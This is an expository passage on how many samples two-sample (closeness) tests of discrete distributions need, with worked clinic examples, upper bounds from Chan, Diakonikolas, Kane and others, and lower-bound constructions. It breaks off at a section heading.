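# How many samples it takes to tell whether two data sets come from the same distribution

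## What a two-sample test decides, and what counts as enough samples

Statisticians use two-sample tests to judge whether two sets of observations came from the same probability distribution. Formal work on such questions goes back to Karl Pearson's χ² test of 1900, and for most of the following century statisticians studied how a test behaves as the amount of data grows without limit. Around 2000, computer scientists began looking for guarantees that hold for a stated, finite number of observations, even for the worst possible pair of distributions. Canonne traces both lines of work in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (2023).

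A clinic files every visit under one of four headings, and its manager wants to know whether the mix of visits changed from last month to this month. Chance alone will make the raw counts differ, so the question is whether the probabilities behind them changed. We assume that each month has its own unknown probabilities for the four headings and that each record is an independent draw from them. Independence fails if, for example, a family of five comes in with the same stomach bug. A two-sample test, called a closeness test in computer science, takes m records from each month and outputs "same" or "different".

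A two-sample test makes a type I error, or false alarm, if it answers "different" when the two distributions are equal. It makes a type II error, or miss, if it answers "same" when they differ. The standard success condition requires the test to be right with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the distributions are equal or at least a distance ε apart. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size m for which some test meets this condition on every such pair.

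Many papers fix δ at 1/3. A tester can lower it by splitting the data into batches, running the test on each, and taking the majority answer. Canonne calculates that 18 ln(1/δ) batches are enough to reach a smaller δ, so 83 batches turn a test that errs a third of the time into one that errs at most 1% of the time. The number of samples therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/δ), and for some problems a better test reduces this factor to √log(1/δ).

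### Why the condition needs a gap

No test can reliably give the right answer on every pair of unequal distributions, however close. Suppose one visit in a million has moved from one heading to another since last month. A sample of 1,000 records from this month has at most a 0.1% chance of containing such a visit. If it contains none, the data are exactly what an unchanged month would have produced, so a test that raises few false alarms will almost always miss the change.

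More records make a small change easier to detect, but any fixed number of records can miss a change that is small enough. Goldreich (2016) gives a construction in *Lecture Notes for Testing Properties of Distributions* that shows this for any number of samples s. It starts with n equally likely values, subtracts 1/(2ns) from the probability of every value but the last, and adds the total to the last. This moves less than 1/(2s) of the probability, so there is at least a 50% chance that s samples show no sign of the change. Moving less probability brings that chance as close to 100% as desired.

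The test therefore needs a threshold ε. If the true distance is between 0 and ε, the test may answer either way, so whoever is asking chooses ε according to how large a change would matter. They don't need to know the true distance beforehand. Canonne describes a search that runs the test with ε = 1, then ½, then ¼, and stops at the first "different". Each stage is allowed a smaller error probability than the last, which keeps the total below δ. The search detects a large change after few samples, and its overhead is at most doubly logarithmic in the distance. It continues to the smallest ε only when the months have the same distribution.

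### Total variation, the best event to bet on

The distance still needs a definition. Let the clinic's true percentages be these:

| Heading | Last month | This month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ups | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Injuries | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Prescriptions | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Infections | 10% | 25% | −15 |

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. At the clinic, that event is "check-up or prescription", which had probability 0.60 last month and has 0.45 this month, a difference of 0.15. Adding injuries to the event leaves the difference unchanged, and adding infections reduces it. TV also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the category probabilities, here (0.10 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2. Some papers leave out the half. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of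 Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) measures ε by the full sum, called the ℓ1 distance, so the clinic's 0.15 becomes 0.30.

Total variation (TV) distance is appealing mainly because a small value limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. If the distributions of last month's and this month's records are within a TV distance of 0.15, a sorting rule that misroutes 5% of last month's records misroutes at most 20% of this month's. Applying the same processing to both sets of records cannot increase the distance. With continuous data, however, TV is too demanding to test without assumptions about the densities. One common substitute is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and across samples.

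### With both distributions known

TV also determines the lowest error rate possible when guessing which distribution a single record came from. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws one record from last month's distribution on heads or this month's on tails, and hands it to a player who knows the whole table. The player's best guess is "last month" for check-ups and prescriptions and "this month" for the rest. This guess is right 60% of the time after heads and 55% after tails, so the player errs with probability 0.425, which is ½ − ½ × 0.15, where 0.15 is the TV.

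No rule does better. A rule without randomness is determined by the set S of records on which the player says "this month". If p is last month's distribution and q is this month's, the two error probabilities are p(S) and 1 − q(S), which add up to 1 − (q(S) − p(S)). By definition, q(S) − p(S) is at most TV, so the sum is at least 1 − TV and the average is at least ½ − ½TV. A randomized rule averages over such sets, so the same bound holds. This is the Neyman–Pearson bound, and the player's rule attains it.

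The same bound applies to m records if we treat the whole batch as one observation. The TV between batches is at most m times the TV between single records because, as in the one-in-a-million example, each record adds at most one more chance for the difference to show. The best average error is therefore at least ½ − ½ · m · TV. To bring it down to 10%, the clinic's player needs at least 0.8/0.15 ≈ 5.3 records, so at least six.

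*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to restate the need for a minimum gap between the distributions. If the clean and tampered distributions need only be unequal, and the data may take infinitely many values, no detector is guaranteed to beat a coin toss on every pair of distributions, even when both are known.

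One test compares the share of check-ups and prescriptions in the batch with 52.5%, halfway between 60% and 45%. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent draws strays far from its expected value. With m records, it bounds the probability of each of the two errors by e^(−mε²/2), where ε is the TV distance between the distributions. So 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² records are always enough to keep each error probability at or below δ. For the clinic at δ = 0.1, that is 205 records.

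Six and 205 are far apart, and the number of samples needed depends on more than TV. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) restates the classical result that this number is, up to constant factors, one over the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all values. The squared distance lies between TV² and 2TV. For the clinic it is about 0.045, which suggests a few dozen records.

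Two pairs of coins can have the same TV distance but need very different numbers of tosses to tell apart. A coin that never lands heads and one that lands heads 1% of the time are 0.01 apart in TV. A single head identifies the 1% coin, and 299 tosses bring its chance of showing no heads below 5%. A fair coin and a 51% coin are also 0.01 apart, but telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 tosses. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use the never-heads pair to show that the two kinds of error can require different numbers of samples to control. If we guess the 1% coin whenever a head appears and the never-heads coin otherwise, we never mistake the never-heads coin for the 1% coin, but making the opposite mistake rarer takes more tosses.

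### When one or both distributions are unknown

The clinic's manager has no such table. If the manager knew both months' distributions, the problem would be simple hypothesis testing, which was just solved. If the manager knows last month's percentages exactly, say from a long archive, but has only samples from this month, the problem calls for an identity test. If the manager has only samples for both months, it calls for a two-sample test.

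Knowing less about the distributions can't make the task easier. Canonne explains that someone who knows one distribution can generate artificial samples from it and give them to a two-sample test, so any two-sample test can also serve as an identity test with the same number of samples. Pichler and colleagues similarly order detectors of tampered training data by the information available to them, from both distributions down to only the suspect data and some clean examples.

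The manager doesn't know which event to bet on. The 1/ε² recipe worked because the player could read "check-up or prescription" off the table. The manager could instead estimate both distributions in full and compare the estimates, which takes on the order of k/ε² samples for k possible values, though better tests need far fewer. The manager could also use part of the data to learn a good event, and a separate theory covers how many samples learning needs.

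A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learning procedure has a single sample bound that holds for every allowed distribution and depends only on the chosen accuracy a and confidence 1 − δ. Given that many labelled examples, the procedure must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error rate is at most a above that of the best rule in the class. In the simplest case, the rules are thresholds on a line, such as "fever if the temperature exceeds t", and some true threshold labels every example correctly. The procedure picks any threshold between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Its error rate can exceed a only if no example landed in the stretch of probability a just above the true threshold, or none landed in the matching stretch just below. Each of these events has probability at most e^(−am), where m is the number of examples,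 so ln(2/δ)/a examples are enough however the temperatures are distributed. For a = δ = 0.05, that is 74 examples.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size v of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that label a temperature "yes" when it is above some threshold have v = 1, because they can label a single temperature either way but can't label the lower of two temperatures "yes" and the higher "no". Intervals ("yes between s and t") have v = 2, because they can label any two points in every way, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. When the distribution is unrestricted, a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC-learnable exactly when v is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to v. The VC dimension also affects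 how many draws are needed to compare samples. With about (v + ln(1/δ))/a² draws, up to a constant factor, the observed frequencies of all the events in the class are within a of their true probabilities at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the class contains infinitely many events.

### Setting the threshold by reshuffling

Unknown distributions cause a second problem. The player took the 52.5% cut-off from the table, but the manager needs another way to decide how large a difference is too large. The usual method is a permutation test. The manager chooses a statistic T that tends to be large when the months differ, such as the gap between their shares of infections, and computes it for the real data. The manager then pools all the records, shuffles them, splits them into two piles of the original sizes and computes T again. After M shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1)/(M + 1),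 where k is the number of shuffles that gave a T at least as large as the real one. If k is 20 after 999 shuffles, the p-value is 21/1,000, and a manager who tolerates 5% false alarms answers "different".

If both months share one distribution and the records are independent, the pooled records are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The real split is then no more likely to be extreme than a shuffled one, so it ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) set out this result in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, and it holds for any statistic fixed in advance and any sample size. Very small samples, however, limit how low the p-value can go. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the minimum as 1/n! for n pooled observations in general, but it is higher for a two-sample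 comparison because many orderings produce the same two groups. Three records a month allow only 20 splits, so no p-value over the full set of splits can fall below 0.05.

A poorly chosen set of shuffles can make a permutation test raise too many false alarms. Ramdas and colleagues give an example with four values, where T is the sum of the first two and the analyst uses only three orderings: the original and two that swap the first pair with the last pair. The p-value is then 1/3 whenever the first pair has the larger sum. That happens half the time, so a test meant to raise false alarms in a third of cases raises them in half. Including an extra random permutation in the formula fixes this. The problem matters in practice for data with dates, where an analyst may want to let records move only a short way in time. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) shows that limiting shuffles by distance can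 produce far too many false alarms, even when the data are exchangeable.

A test may refute exchangeability, but *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in dependence, proves that no procedure can certify it from a single data record. If the family of five comes back every week in only one of the months, the permutation test may report a difference that comes from a failure of independence.

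The permutation test does not by itself limit how often a real difference is missed. More shuffles help only up to a point. *Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that, for one standard type of statistic, a number of shuffles that doesn't depend on sample size or dimension gives nearly the same power as using every possible shuffle. Beyond that, the miss rate depends on the statistic and on m. If injuries make up 30% of visits in both of the clinic's months, a test that compares only injuries will raise the alarm no more often with a million records than with a hundred.

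## The best test when data take finitely many values

With four headings, the clinic's manager needs few enough records to estimate both distributions in full. Suppose the clinic replaces the four headings with a million detailed codes, so that k = 1,000,000. In a sample of m records, the observed share of a code with probability p typically misses p by about √(p/m). Over all the codes, these errors add up to at most √(k/m), which they reach when the codes are equally likely. Reducing the sum to ε takes k/ε² records, or 100 million from each month at ε = 0.1. Chan and colleagues note that no method of learning an arbitrary distribution can use fewer records than this, up to a constant factor.

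With much smaller samples, the manager learns almost nothing by comparing the observed shares. Suppose the million codes are equally likely in both months and each sample has 215,000 records. Most codes in one sample don't occur in the other, and the TV distance between the two sets of observed shares is about 0.82, although the true distance is zero. A good test can still work with samples of roughly this size, because it relies on codes that occur more than once and doesn't estimate individual probabilities.

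### Counting coincidences

Two records coincide if they have the same code. Two records from last month coincide with probability Σp², two from this month with probability Σq², and one from each month with probability Σpq. The squared ℓ2 distance between the months is Σ(p − q)² = Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq. So if the months differ, records from the same month coincide more often, on average over the two months, than records from different months. For the clinic's original four headings, the three probabilities are 0.300, 0.265 and 0.265, so the squared distance is 0.300 + 0.265 − 0.530 = 0.035.

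Coincidences appear early because m records contain m(m − 1)/2 pairs. This is the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With a million equally likely codes, the chance of at least one coincidence reaches one half after about 1,200 records.

In *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010), Batu, Fortnow and colleagues turned this idea into the first two-sample test whose sample size grows more slowly than k. They published a preliminary version in 2000. Their test for ℓ2 distance needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, however many codes there are. But a small ℓ2 distance does not imply a small TV distance. If last month's visits are spread evenly over half of the million codes and this month's over the other half, the TV distance is 1, the largest possible, but the ℓ2 distance is only 0.002.

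A test that uses the ℓ2 distance to detect a TV distance of ε must measure the ℓ2 distance to within about ε/√k. This takes too many samples if any code is very common. Batu and colleagues therefore estimate the shares of codes with probability above (ε/k)^(2/3), about one in 46,000 in the example, directly and use coincidences only for the rest. The whole test takes on the order of k^(2/3) log k/ε^(8/3) samples.

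With constants left out, that formula gives about 64 million records at k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, not far below the number needed to learn the distributions. The test's advantage over learning grows with k. According to Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, Paul Valiant later proved that k^(2/3) is the right dependence on k, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is fixed. Chan and colleagues settled the right dependence on ε in 2013.

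### The statistic, worked by hand

The test of Chan and colleagues has three steps:

1. Draw m records from each month, and let X and Y be the numbers of times a given code occurs in the first and second sample.
2. Compute Z = Σ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y), summing over all codes that occur at least once.
3. Answer "same" if Z is at most C√m, for a suitable constant C, and "different" otherwise.

Take ten records from each month under the old four headings, with counts (5, 3, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 4, 2):

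| Heading | X | Y | (X − Y)² | X + Y | Term in Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check-ups | 5 | 1 | 16 | 6 | 10/6 |
| Injuries | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Prescriptions | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | −1/3 |
| Infections | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The terms add up to Z = 4/3. With C = 1 the cut-off would be √10 ≈ 3.2, so the test would return "same". The manager can also set the cut-off with a permutation test, which reshuffles the records. Of the 184,756 ways to split these 20 records into two groups of ten, about 23% give a Z of at least 4/3, so this test also returns "same".

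Z is closely related to Pearson's χ². For two samples of equal size, the χ² statistic is Σ(X − Y)²/(X + Y), and Z is this sum minus the number of distinct codes that occurred. Subtracting that number makes little difference with four headings. With a million codes and far fewer records, the number of codes that occur varies from sample to sample, and the subtraction keeps the average of Z at zero when the two months have the same distribution.

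When a code occurs j = X + Y times in total and is equally likely in both months, each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either sample, as in j tosses of a fair coin. The squared difference between the numbers of heads and tails averages j, so (X − Y)² does too. Subtracting X + Y = j leaves an average of exactly zero, whatever the code's probability.

A code that occurs once contributes (1 − 1)/1 = 0 to Z. A code that occurs twice contributes +1 if both occurrences are in the same sample and −1 if they are in different samples. When most codes are rare, Z is therefore close to the number of coincidences within samples minus the number across them.

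### How the mean and the spread give the sample size

Suppose a code has probabilities p and q in the two months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if it occurs j times in total, its term averages (j − 1)((p − q)/(p + q))². For example, a code that is twice as likely in one month as in the other adds 1/9 on average when it occurs twice in total. None of these averages is negative, so differences in one code can't cancel differences in another. Summing over all the codes, they show that the mean of Z is at least 2m²ε²/(2k + m) when the TV distance is ε.

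The test works once this mean is well above the random variation in Z. If the two months have the same distribution, the term for a code that occurs j times across both months has variance 2(j − 1)/j, which is below 2 however common the code is. Dividing by X + Y keeps the variance this small; without the division, a few very common codes would dominate the sum. Only codes that occur at least twice add variance, and 2m records can contain at most min{k, m} such codes. In their proof, Chan and colleagues let the sample size vary randomly around m, which makes the counts of different codes independent. The variances therefore add, and their total is at most 2 min{k, m}.

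By Chebyshev's inequality, any quantity lies more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². A cut-off of C√m therefore limits the false-alarm probability to the order of 1/C². When the months differ, the variance has an extra term of at most 5mΣ(p − q)²/(p + q), but the mean grows fast enough to outweigh it.

When m is smaller than k, the mean of Z is of order m²ε²/k and its spread is of order √m. The mean exceeds the spread when m^(3/2) reaches k/ε², that is, when m reaches k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). When m is larger than k, the mean is of order mε², but the spread stops growing at about √k, so m must reach √k/ε². In this range the cut-off must be a multiple of √k. The published pseudocode uses √m throughout, which would raise the required m to order 1/ε⁴, but the proof's variance bound supports the smaller cut-off.

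The sample complexity of two-sample testing over k values is therefore

Θ(max{k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), k^(1/2)/ε²}).

The symbol Θ means that this many samples are sufficient and necessary, up to constant factors. The two terms both equal k when ε = k^(−1/4), which is about 0.032 for a million codes. The table compares the three tasks for k = 1,000,000, with constants left out.

| Task | Order of the sample size | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.032 | ε = 0.01 |
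|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a distribution | k/ε² | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Closeness testing, both distributions unknown | max{k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²} | 215,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Identity testing, one distribution known | √k/ε² | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Knowing last month's distribution exactly cuts the number of records the manager needs by about half at ε = 0.1. Below ε = 0.032, it reduces that number by at most a constant factor.

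The constants matter when planning a sample. At the formula's m = 215,000 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed mean of Z is about 420 and √m is about 460, so a real difference would not yet stand out. A million records from each month, about five times as many, are enough. The variance of Z is then at most 2 million if the distributions are equal, and a cut-off of 2,450 keeps the false alarm rate below one third. At a TV distance of 0.1, the mean is at least 6,667 and the variance at most 3 million, so by Chebyshev's inequality the test misses the difference at most 17% of the time. Learning the distributions would still take a hundred times more records.

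### Testing in ℓ2 distance, and splitting common values

Chan and colleagues also give an optimal test for ℓ2 distance that leaves out the division. On average, the sum Σ((X − Y)² − X − Y) is exactly m² times the squared ℓ2 distance. For the twenty records above, the sum is 10 − 6 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the estimated squared distance is 4/100 and the estimated distance is 0.2. If Σp² and Σq² are both at most b, detecting an ℓ2 distance of ε takes on the order of √b/ε² samples.

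A TV distance of ε implies an ℓ2 distance of at least 2ε/√k, so this test can detect it with on the order of √b · k/ε² samples. When all codes are about equally likely, b is about 1/k and the test needs on the order of √k/ε² samples, the same as for identity testing. If a single code accounts for half the visits, b is at least 1/4 and the number of samples rises to the order of k/ε², which is as many as learning the distribution takes.

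Chan and colleagues improved the older two-part method by estimating the common codes better and strengthening the ℓ2 test. This reduced the number of records needed to k^(2/3)/ε², or a million in the example, leaving out constants. They suggested that reducing it further required a more direct statistic such as Z. Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, showed that the ℓ2 test was good enough after all. The older method used unnecessary records to learn the probabilities of the common codes, and they avoided this by splitting those codes into pieces.

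Suppose the manager knows last month's percentages: 40% check-ups, 30% injuries, 20% prescriptions and 10% infections. The manager splits check-ups into two artificial headings and assigns each check-up to one of them by a coin toss, then does the same with injuries. Last month's distribution over the six headings is now 20%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 10%. The TV distance between the months hasn't changed, because the differences between the months in the two halves of a split heading have the same sign and add up to the original difference.

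Diakonikolas and Kane split each value of known probability q into 1 + ⌊kq⌋ pieces, where ⌊kq⌋ is kq rounded down. This produces at most 2k pieces, each with probability at most 1/k. The ℓ2 test then needs only √k/ε² samples, which gives a short proof of the known bound for identity testing.

In closeness testing the manager doesn't know which codes are common, but can find out by drawing s extra records from one month. A code that occurs twice among them is split into three pieces, and a code that doesn't occur stays whole. On average this reduces the sum of squared probabilities to at most 1/s, so the ℓ2 test needs about k/(√s ε²) records. The total, s + k/(√s ε²), is smallest when s is about k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), and both terms are then about that size. More than about k extra records would create too many pieces, and with s capped at k the test needs about √k/ε² records. This reproduces the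 formula of Chan and colleagues. It also explains why closeness testing can take more samples than identity testing, since the extra samples are needed to find the common values.

### When one sample is larger than the other

The same argument covers a manager who has a large archive from last month and only a few records from this month. Let m₁ be the number of archive records and m₂ the number of new ones. The archive supplies the records for splitting, and the ℓ2 test then needs

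m₂ of order max{k/(√m₁ ε²), √k/ε²}.

This holds when m₁ is at least the equal-sample requirement. The ℓ2 test also uses m₂ of the archive's records, which at most doubles the number required from the archive.

Until m₁ reaches k, an archive four times as large halves the number of new records. For a million codes at ε = 0.1, with constants left out:

| Archive records, m₁ | New records, m₂ |
|---|---|
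| 215,000 | 215,000 |
| 500,000 | 141,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

An archive of about k records is therefore as useful as exact knowledge of last month's distribution, up to a constant factor.

Bhattacharya and Valiant had proved the same trade-off and a matching lower bound a year earlier, but only for ε above k^(−1/12). With a million codes, that means ε above 0.32, so their theorem doesn't cover the example. Diakonikolas and Kane removed the restriction.

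Bhattacharya and Valiant use a version of Z that weights the counts by the sample sizes, replacing the numerator with (m₂X − m₁Y)² − (m₂²X + m₁²Y). This version becomes too noisy when m₁ is close to k and m₂ is close to √k, because a few codes may by chance occur twice in the small sample and never in the large one, and each adds a very large term. They therefore add a check that counts the codes occurring twice in the small sample, weighting each by 1/(X + 1) so that it counts for less if it is also common in the archive.

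They tried the weighted Z on words from the Google Books collection. For a pair such as "wolf" and "fox", they took 1,000 occurrences of the first and between 50 and 1,000 of the second, and compared the words that followed them. Averaged over 200 trials, Z clearly separated pairs of similar words from pairs of samples for the same word. The TV distance between observed shares did not, particularly for small samples.

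Having two "wolf" samples as a reference doesn't solve this problem. Bhattacharya and Valiant restricted "fox" to its 100 most common continuations and compared a small sample of these with the large "wolf" sample. Over much of the range, its distance from the large sample was indistinguishable from that of a second small "wolf" sample, although Z easily told the two cases apart. A small sample from a broad distribution misses most of the rare values, so it lies far from a large sample of the same distribution. A small sample from a different distribution concentrated on common values can be just as close to that large sample.

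Unequal samples are especially useful when one reference set serves many comparisons. Bhattacharya and Valiant apply them to a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between k states. To check whether the starting state still affects the chain's distribution after t steps, they compare the distribution reached from each state with the average over all k starting states. They sample the average once, with about k draws, and then need only about √k draws for each starting state. The total is about k^(3/2) · t steps, up to logarithmic factors, whereas equal samples had required k^(5/3) · t.

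### When errors must be rare

A manager who checks thousands of clinics needs an error probability much smaller than one third, since even rare false alarms add up. Taking a majority vote over batches can reduce the error probability to δ, but ignoring constants, it multiplies the number of records needed by log(1/δ). For δ = 1/1,000,000, that factor is about 13.8, which raises the number from 215,000 to about 3 million. Batching is wasteful because it discards every coincidence between records in different batches.

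Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found the exact order when one test uses all the records together:

Θ(k^(2/3) log^(1/3)(1/δ)/ε^(4/3) + (√(k log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε²).

In the example, the largest term is about 517,000, a sixth of the number of records that repetition needs. The last term, log(1/δ)/ε², doesn't depend on k. It has the same order as the number of records that Hoeffding's inequality gave for a player who knows both distributions, and it becomes the largest term once log(1/δ) exceeds k.

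Their test draws two samples from each month. If a code has counts X and X′ in last month's samples and Y and Y′ in this month's, it contributes

|X − Y| + |X′ − Y′| − |X − X′| − |Y − Y′|.

The two subtracted terms measure how far apart two samples from the same month fall. If both months have the same distribution, all four differences have the same average, so the total averages zero. The sum of |X − Y| alone would not work, because it is positive even when the distributions match, and for some distributions it isn't smallest then.

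Changing one record changes this sum by only a small fixed amount, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. It gives a much stronger guarantee than Chebyshev's because the probability of a deviation t falls exponentially in t²/m. The test can therefore use a cut-off of order √(m log(1/δ)). Setting the mean m²ε²/k equal to that cut-off gives the k^(2/3) log^(1/3)(1/δ)/ε^(4/3) term. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the original Z also achieves the optimal order, but a simple argument with McDiarmid's inequality does not prove this when m is as large as k.

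The difficult step is to show that the mean is large enough when the months differ. The 2020 proof relies on special properties of Poisson random variables. Canonne and Sun (2022) instead use an identity that expresses the average of an absolute value as an integral. The identity involves the characteristic function of a count X, which is the average of e^(itX) as a function of t. If u and v are the characteristic functions of a code's counts in the two months, the code's average contribution is (2/π)∫|u(t) − v(t)|²/t² dt, taken over all positive t. The integrand is never negative, so integrating over any convenient range of positive t gives a lower bound on the whole integral.

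Canonne and Sun also give explicit constants, which they did not try to optimise. For a million codes at ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/3, these constants guarantee success with about 235 million records from each month, whereas a million sufficed for Z. A proof of the best order of growth can therefore still give a poor estimate of the sample size for a particular problem.

Identity testing requires on the order of (√(k log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that when the archive has m₁ records, the size m₂ of the other data set must be of order (k√(log(1/δ)/min{k, m₁}) + log(1/δ))/ε².

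### Distributions that need fewer samples

All these formulas give the number of records needed for the hardest pair of distributions over k values, and many pairs need fewer. Diakonikolas and Kane give a test that adapts to the data without knowing either distribution in advance. If the codes are nearly equally likely, it needs about √k/ε² records, up to logarithmic factors, the same as identity testing. If almost all visits fall under 100 equally common codes, it needs about √100/ε² records, or 1,000 at ε = 0.1, and the other 999,900 codes barely change that number.

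They also consider distributions in which some codes are rare, with probability about 1/k, and others are more common, with probability about x. The hardest value of x is ε^(4/3)/k^(2/3), which is about one in 215,000 in the example, so a sample of 215,000 records contains each common code about once. The common codes produce many coincidences by chance, which can hide the few coincidences among rare codes whose probabilities have changed. If the common codes were much more common, a small sample could identify them.

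Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions*, derive upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for each shape of distribution. A distribution's shape is roughly how many values have probabilities between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. The uniform distribution is the hardest for identity testing but not for closeness testing. They also find that closeness testing is substantially harder than identity testing over a wide range of shapes.

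## Lower bounds, and the cost of asking for near-equality

The sample complexity is k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) only if some test succeeds with that many records and no test succeeds with far fewer. To prove the second part, we describe one case where the right answer is "same" and another where it is "different", and show that with so few records the two cases produce nearly the same data.

By the Neyman–Pearson bound, any test's two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − T, where T is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole data set in the two cases. If a test errs at most a third of the time in each case, its error probabilities add up to at most 2/3, so it needs enough records to make T at least 1/3.

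We can also draw the "different" case at random from a large family. A test that works on every member of the family also works on a random one, so to prove a lower bound it is enough to show that data from a random member look like data from the "same" case. Because the choice is random, the tester doesn't know in advance which event to check for a difference.

### A slightly biased coin

Suppose the clinic uses only two codes, and last month each had probability ½. This month the probabilities are either unchanged or ½ + ε and ½ − ε, a TV distance of ε from last month's. Last month's records have the same distribution in both cases, so the problem is to tell a fair coin from a biased one in m tosses. The expected number of heads differs by mε, and the standard deviation of the count is about √m/2. The difference is larger than the typical chance variation only when m is at least of order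 1/ε².

No test can do better than counting heads, because the order of the tosses carries no information. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives an explicit lower bound on the number of tosses, m. It is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. Here it is about 2ε² per toss, and it adds up over independent tosses. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the total, or ε√m, so it can reach 1/3 only when m is at least 1/(9ε²), which is about 1,100 tosses for ε = 0.01.

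A clinic with a million codes might use only two of them, so this bound holds for every k, but it doesn't grow with k. To get a bound that does, we have to spread the difference over many codes.

### Random bumps on a uniform distribution

Suppose each of last month's visits was equally likely to fall under any of k codes. For the "different" case, we pair up the codes and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which code has probability (1 + 2ε)/k this month and which has (1 − 2ε)/k. The two months' distributions are then ε apart in TV. The tester may know everything about this procedure except how the coins landed.

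A single record from this month can't help us tell a bumpy month from a flat one, because each code still has probability 1/k when we average over the coins. The useful evidence is in repeated codes, since two records share a code with probability (1 + 4ε²)/k in a bumpy month and 1/k in a flat one. As in the birthday problem, a sample of far fewer than √k records will usually contain no repeats.

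Even with more than √k records, the excess coincidences must stand out from chance variation. With a million codes, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 records, a flat month produces about 50 coincidences, give or take 7, and a bumpy month produces 2 more. With 100,000 records, a flat month produces about 5,000, give or take 71, and a bumpy month produces 200 more. In general, with m records, the excess is 2m²ε²/k and the spread is m/√(2k), so m must be of order √k/ε².

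This rules out tests that count coincidences. To rule out all other tests, we bound the χ² divergence between a random bumpy month's records and a flat month's. The χ² divergence of a distribution a from a distribution b is Σ(a − b)²/b, and TV is at most half its square root. When we expand the square, we compare two bumpy months whose coins are tossed independently. Their bumps agree on about half the pairs and disagree on the rest, so most contributions cancel, and the divergence is at most e^(16m²ε⁴/k) − 1. T is therefore below 1/3 as long as m is below about 0.15√k/ε². In the example, no test can succeed with 15,000 records.

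Chan and colleagues use a more general theorem, proved by Gregory and Paul Valiant in 2013. Suppose value i has probability pᵢ, and a second distribution is made by adding a random bump of size εᵢ to each pᵢ. Telling the two distributions apart takes at least a constant times 1/√(Σεᵢ⁴/pᵢ²) samples. Setting pᵢ = 1/k and εᵢ = 2ε/k gives a constant times √k/(4ε²). The theorem also implies that no ℓ2 test can improve on √b/ε² samples, where b is the bound on the sum of squared probabilities.

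### Common codes that hide the rare ones

The tester in the bump construction knew last month's distribution, so √k/ε² is a lower bound for identity testing as well. Closeness testing takes more when ε is above k^(−1/4). To prove this, Chan and colleagues divide the codes into three groups. For a million codes and ε = 0.1, the groups are:

| Group | Number of codes | Probability of each code in use | Months that use it if "same" | Months that use it if "different" |
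|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 194,000 | 1 in 215,000 | Both | Both |
| Rare, first set | 250,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | Both | Last month only |
| Rare, second set | 250,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | Neither | This month only |

In either case, common codes account for 90% of each month's visits and rare codes for the other 10%. One month alone doesn't help, since the two rare sets differ only in their names. The evidence is in coincidences between the months, because rare codes from last month can recur this month only if the answer is "same". With 20,000 records from each month, these recurrences add about 16 coincidences on average to the roughly 1,670, give or take 45, that the common codes produce.

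A tester who knew last month's distribution could leave out the common codes. Without that knowledge, and with fewer than 215,000 records, the tester can't tell whether a code that occurs once in each month is common or rare. When the answer is "same", rare codes add 4m²ε²/k coincidences between the months. The number of coincidences from common codes has a spread of about m√b, where b = ε^(4/3)/k^(2/3) is the probability of one common code. The extra coincidences exceed this spread when m is of order k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

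### Valiant's moment-matching theorem

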